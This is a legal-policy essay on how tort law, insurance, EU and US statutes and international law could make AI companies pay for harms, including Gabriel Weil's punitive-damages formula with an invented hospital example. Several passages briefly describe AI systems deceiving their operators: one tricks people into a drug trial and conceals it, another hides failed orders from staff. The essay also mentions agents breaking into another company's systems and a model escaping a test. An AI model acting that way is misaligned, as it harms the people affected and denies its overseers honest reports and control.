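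The trial judge dismissed both women's claims. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court reversed him and held that strict liability protects bystanders as well as buyers. Waters therefore didn't have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. Courts in Michigan and Connecticut had already ruled the same way, but Justice Peters went further and wrote that bystanders "should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user". A driver coming the other way, unlike a buyer, can't inspect the car or choose a reputable maker. An Arizona court later adopted this reasoning in *Caruth v. Mariani*.

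The ruling helps only if the product has a defect. The Rambler's drive shaft fell out because of one, but leaded gasoline worked as Ethyl had designed it to. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, an American law professor, says that a manufacturing defect in AI would mean something like shipping a model with the wrong weights, which is not what worries people. To prove a design defect, a plaintiff must usually point to a reasonable alternative design. That might have worked against leaded gasoline, since alcohol blends also stopped engine knock, but nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable AI system that is reliably safe.

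A negligence claim faces much the same difficulty, because the plaintiff must name a precaution that a careful company would have taken. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed to make the trip or could have used a smaller car. A person injured by an AI system would similarly struggle to argue that the company should never have built it.

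### Abnormally dangerous activities

If you blast rock with dynamite and the rubble hits your neighbour, you must pay, however careful you were. The same applies if your pet tiger bites off his hand. Weil uses these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* to explain strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case about a flooded coal mine, is an early example.

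An activity counts as abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer article, Weil writes that training and releasing AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties could meet this test. Judges would decide whether it does. Weil told AXRP that they are currently unlikely to treat any software development as abnormally dangerous, but he thinks they could do so without departing far from existing law.

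In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues against a general rule of strict liability. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals money from someone's crypto wallet. Under such a rule, the developer would have to pay for the theft. Developers would then have a reason to make their models less helpful to everyone, because they would pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

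In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes subsidies to reward those wider benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised company would have a reason to refuse any request that might lead to a lawsuit. To change that, a subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and he doubts that any legislature will enact one that does.

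Ramakrishnan sees two legal obstacles even to a narrower rule covering only unusually dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. First, courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so a gun shop isn't strictly liable for a shooting. Second, under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous, and he expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies learn to build them.

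Both obstacles are smaller if the company runs the system itself. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so its position was more like that of someone using dynamite than that of the shop that sold it. Very few companies train frontier models, though many people use AI. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for training and testing than for sales to the public. A strict liability claim would still depend on physical harm, which a break-in may not cause.

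Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, that strict liability would make companies buy insurance for injuries that many people's health insurance already covers. Customers would pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices, perhaps more than the added safety was worth to them. This objection is serious for users, but it is less persuasive for someone who buys no AI and has no health insurance, since she doesn't pay the higher price and has no coverage to duplicate.

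Ramakrishnan would rather keep negligence and make it easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. But he thinks any liability can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing dangers, because their findings may help someone sue them. DuPont's decision to "do the study after we are sued" suggests he is right. He concludes that AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs, whatever courts do afterwards.

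### Damages that nobody can collect

Strict liability also can't make a company pay more than it has. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they compare a rule's costs with its benefits. On that figure, the largest policy would cover:

$10 billion ÷ $10 million = 1,000 deaths

A disaster that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion in damages, a thousand times what such a policy would cover. The company would go bankrupt, and most of the victims' families would get little or nothing. A larger disaster might leave no working courts, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim.

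This affects what companies do beforehand as well as what victims get afterwards. If liability for 10,000 deaths would bankrupt a company, its shareholders would lose no more if it caused 10 million deaths. The company may still care about the difference for moral reasons, but the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent the additional deaths.

### How Weil would make companies pay in advance

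Weil proposes to charge companies for the risk of a disaster whose damages could never be collected when they cause a smaller one. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks or pressures people into joining and conceals this from its operators. Some participants fall seriously ill and could sue for their injuries. But a system that deceives its operators might have done something far worse, so Weil would add punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to reflect that risk.

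*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his formula for the punitive damages due to each plaintiff:

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected cost of disasters too large for anyone to compensate, which is their probability multiplied by their size. Cₚ is the plaintiff's loss and Cₜ is the total loss for which people can sue, so the first fraction divides N among the plaintiffs in proportion to their losses.

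The second fraction gives more to plaintiffs whose injuries are closely connected to the larger danger. Suppose a company could have taken a precaution that would have halved the expected harm to a plaintiff. If the precaution would also have halved the risk of disaster, Eₚ is 1. If it would have reduced that risk by only 10%, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average Eₚ for all the injuries.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI agent that orders medicines. The patients didn't choose it, and some of them are injured. The numbers below are invented.

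| Item | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Risk of a catastrophe, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it before release | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of the catastrophe | $10 trillion |
| N, the expected cost | $1 billion |
| Cₜ, the patients' total losses | $50 million |
| Losses because the agent hid failed orders from staff | $25 million, with Eₚ = 0.9 |
| Losses because the agent misread doctors' notes | $25 million, with Eₚ = 0.3 |
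| Eₐ, the average | 0.6 |

Take two patients who each lost $1 million. The first was injured because the agent hid a failed order, and the second because it misread a note. Their punitive damages would be:

First patient: $1 billion × (1/50) × (0.9/0.6) = $30 million

Second patient: $1 billion × (1/50) × (0.3/0.6) = $10 million

If every injured patient sued and won, the punitive damages would add up to $1 billion, the full value of N.

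Suppose that, before release, the company could have spent $100 million to halve the risk of catastrophe, without preventing any of these injuries. If it expected to pay only compensation, the spending would save it nothing. Under Weil's formula, the spending would save it $500 million. If the company prevented only the misread notes, which are ordinary mistakes, it would pay less compensation but still owe $1 billion in punitive damages, most of its bill.

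Weil defines Cₜ as the harm a company should have expected, but suggests measuring it by the harm the system actually did. The two differ when the harm was not certain to happen. If there was only a one-in-ten chance of the $50 million in losses, a company that would owe $1 billion in punitive damages if they occurred would pay only $100 million on average. Using the expected loss of $5 million for Cₜ would correct this, but it would raise the total award to $10 billion, which is about as much as Weil thought an insurer would cover. The rarer the warning cases, the larger the award would have to be, and the more likely it would be to bankrupt the company.

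The money would go to the injured patients, and the first patient would receive 30 times her loss. A farmer abroad whose life the company had also risked would get nothing. That is acceptable if the purpose is to change how companies behave, but it does not compensate everyone they put at risk.

### Objections to the proposal

American law would have to change first. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the plaintiff's loss. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, there is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on a harm that never happened. And in a 2007 tobacco case, *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Weil thinks a legislature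 is more likely than a court to make the changes he wants, though a statute would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. If the jury in the hospital case had settled on 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would have fallen from $1 billion to $100 million. Weil suggests that specialists test whether the system could have caused a particular disaster and, if so, how likely it was to try. The jury would then hear from experts on both sides. He told AXRP that juries' estimates needn't be precise, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low.

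Weil also points out that regulators must make such estimates too, and must do so before they have seen a system fail. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers regulation because it seems more exact. But a regulator could require shutdown controls after concluding only that the risk was too high, whereas a jury would need a number. And we have no record of AI catastrophes with which to check whether estimates by juries or experts are consistently too high or too low.

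The proposal also depends on smaller disasters coming first, or at least on companies expecting them. A capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage. Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges both problems. He told AXRP that there should be a high probability of at least one warning case for a dangerous system before a catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that such cases occur, but not that the most dangerous systems would produce similar warnings.

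### Compulsory insurance and protection from lawsuits

Weil would partly address this by requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Even if a company's executives dismissed the risk, the company would still have to persuade an insurer to cover it or set aside enough capital of its own. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also recommends clear liability and compulsory insurance for AI, with nuclear power as the precedent.

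*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what victims of a nuclear accident could claim by capping the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available. The paper adds that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident could do. Weil rejects this model for AI because it would leave the public to bear the worst losses. He thinks that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody knows how to write equivalent rules for an AI system of unlimited capability.

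*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different exchange, in which private bodies supervised by the government would certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be shielded from liability when customers misused their models. Good certification might prevent more injuries than lawsuits do. But the people injured by such misuse are often third parties, such as the two men killed at Florida State University. Third parties would lose a possible claim in an exchange between the developer and the government, so they should at least get something in return, such as a compensation fund.

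### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation, even if they never bought or used it, and they don't have to prove carelessness.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a person can claim for death or physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Companies can't claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It also would not help a worker who lost his job to an AI system. A girl whose classmates made a fake nude of her would need to show that a defect in the app caused her medically recognised psychological harm.

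Several of the rules suit third parties well:

- If a defect and another person's act together caused the injury, the manufacturer can't use the other person's act to reduce what it owes the victim. A family whose relative was killed by a chatbot user could therefore still claim the full amount, if they proved that the chatbot was defective and contributed to the death.
- A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or its causal role once the claimant has shown that it is likely.
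- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can often sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

But a company can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may withdraw this defence in some circumstances. The defence could matter a great deal for systems that even their developers don't fully understand. A company also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, so a model that escaped from a test in a Californian laboratory might fall outside the directive.

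Claims also expire, usually ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Under a 25-year deadline, a toddler harmed by exhaust from gasoline sold in 1950 would have had until 1975 to sue, but Herbert Needleman didn't publish his study of lead in children's teeth until 1979.

Kierans and colleagues note that the EU had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but abandoned it in early 2025. Victims must rely on national law for negligence claims and for most harms that the product rules leave out.

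### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. They have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to hire any.

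A member of the public can report an incident to the state but can't sue a developer for breaking the act. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for raising concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans, incident reports and enforcement by the attorney general, and gives injured people no new right to sue.

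An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to death, bodily harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from the industry. According to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, companies said they were making a basic tool, like electrical wires. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar comparison with electric motors, whose makers can't control whether someone uses them to build a blender or a bomb. These comparisons are reasonable for a model that a stranger downloads and alters, but most people use a chatbot on the company's own website, where the company can change or withdraw it. In a poll by the same magazine, 79% of respondents said that companies should definitely or probably be liable if people are harmed by following a chatbot's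 advice.

The reporting laws may still help non-users indirectly, because people suing for ordinary negligence can use evidence that companies had to publish. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards can influence what American courts consider reasonable. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found that running a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though many other tugboats also lacked one. If several AI companies publish a precaution and another company ignores it, a victim has a better chance of proving that company was careless.

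A weak safety law could also make victims worse off. The federal law on cigarette labels blocked some of Rose Cipollone's claims, and a national AI law could block claims under state law in the same way. Weil told AXRP that legislators can prevent this with a "savings clause", which states that the new rules don't displace existing rights to sue.

### When the company is in another country

Someone harmed by a foreign company can sue at home, but the courts there may have no power over a company with no assets in the country. Weil suggests that countries, especially the United States and China, could agree to enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts this is feasible. The victim could also sue where the company is based. American courts accept foreign plaintiffs, but a judge may decide that the case should be heard in another country. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed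 thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, an American judge sent the victims' cases to India.

Alternatively, the victim's government can complain to the company's government. The best-known precedent involved a lead and zinc smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphurous fumes drifted across the border and damaged farms in Washington State. The United States took up the farmers' complaints, and Canada agreed to pay $350,000 and submit the rest of the dispute to arbitration. The tribunal awarded another $78,000. In 1941 it held that no country may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, and it ordered controls on the smelter.

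The *Trail Smelter* rule would give someone harmed by foreign AI an argument but no personal right to compensation. That person's government would have to pursue the complaint, and the other government would have to agree to arbitration. The tribunal also required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, which is easier to provide for a scorched field than for a chain of events inside several computer networks. The rule was written for fumes, so a later tribunal would have to extend it to software.

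In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing harm across borders. They apply to lawful activities whose physical consequences could seriously harm another country, and explicitly cover those with a low probability of causing a disaster. A government should assess the risk, require the activity to have its permission, and warn and consult the countries that might be affected. These duties begin before anyone is hurt, which makes them much closer to what people exposed to catastrophic AI risk need.

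The articles also call for foreign victims to have the same access to courts as local ones. But they aren't a treaty, and governments disagree about how far they reflect binding law. They also require physical consequences, so they would probably cover a virus designed with AI, but not a stolen database or a fake nude.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, said in an advisory opinion that every country must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A country that fails to do so may have to stop the wrongful conduct and compensate injured countries that can show a sufficiently direct link between that conduct and their losses. The court said a country can be held responsible even though many others have contributed to the warming. The opinion is more encouraging than the ruling in *Hardwick v. 3M*, in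 which a firefighter lost because he couldn't trace the PFAS in his body to particular companies.

A government could cite the opinion to argue that another country must supervise its AI companies, but only by analogy, because the court was discussing greenhouse gases and the environment. Advisory opinions also aren't binding. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another country would usually need American consent, or a treaty giving the court jurisdiction, to sue the United States there over an American company.

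The judges also described the present generation as "trustees of humanity" who should pass on dignified living conditions. They said governments should consider the interests of future generations in carrying out their existing duties. This gives a government that wants to restrict a dangerous technology some legal support for considering people who will live in 2200. But it doesn't give those people a representative, and only countries can bring cases before the court.
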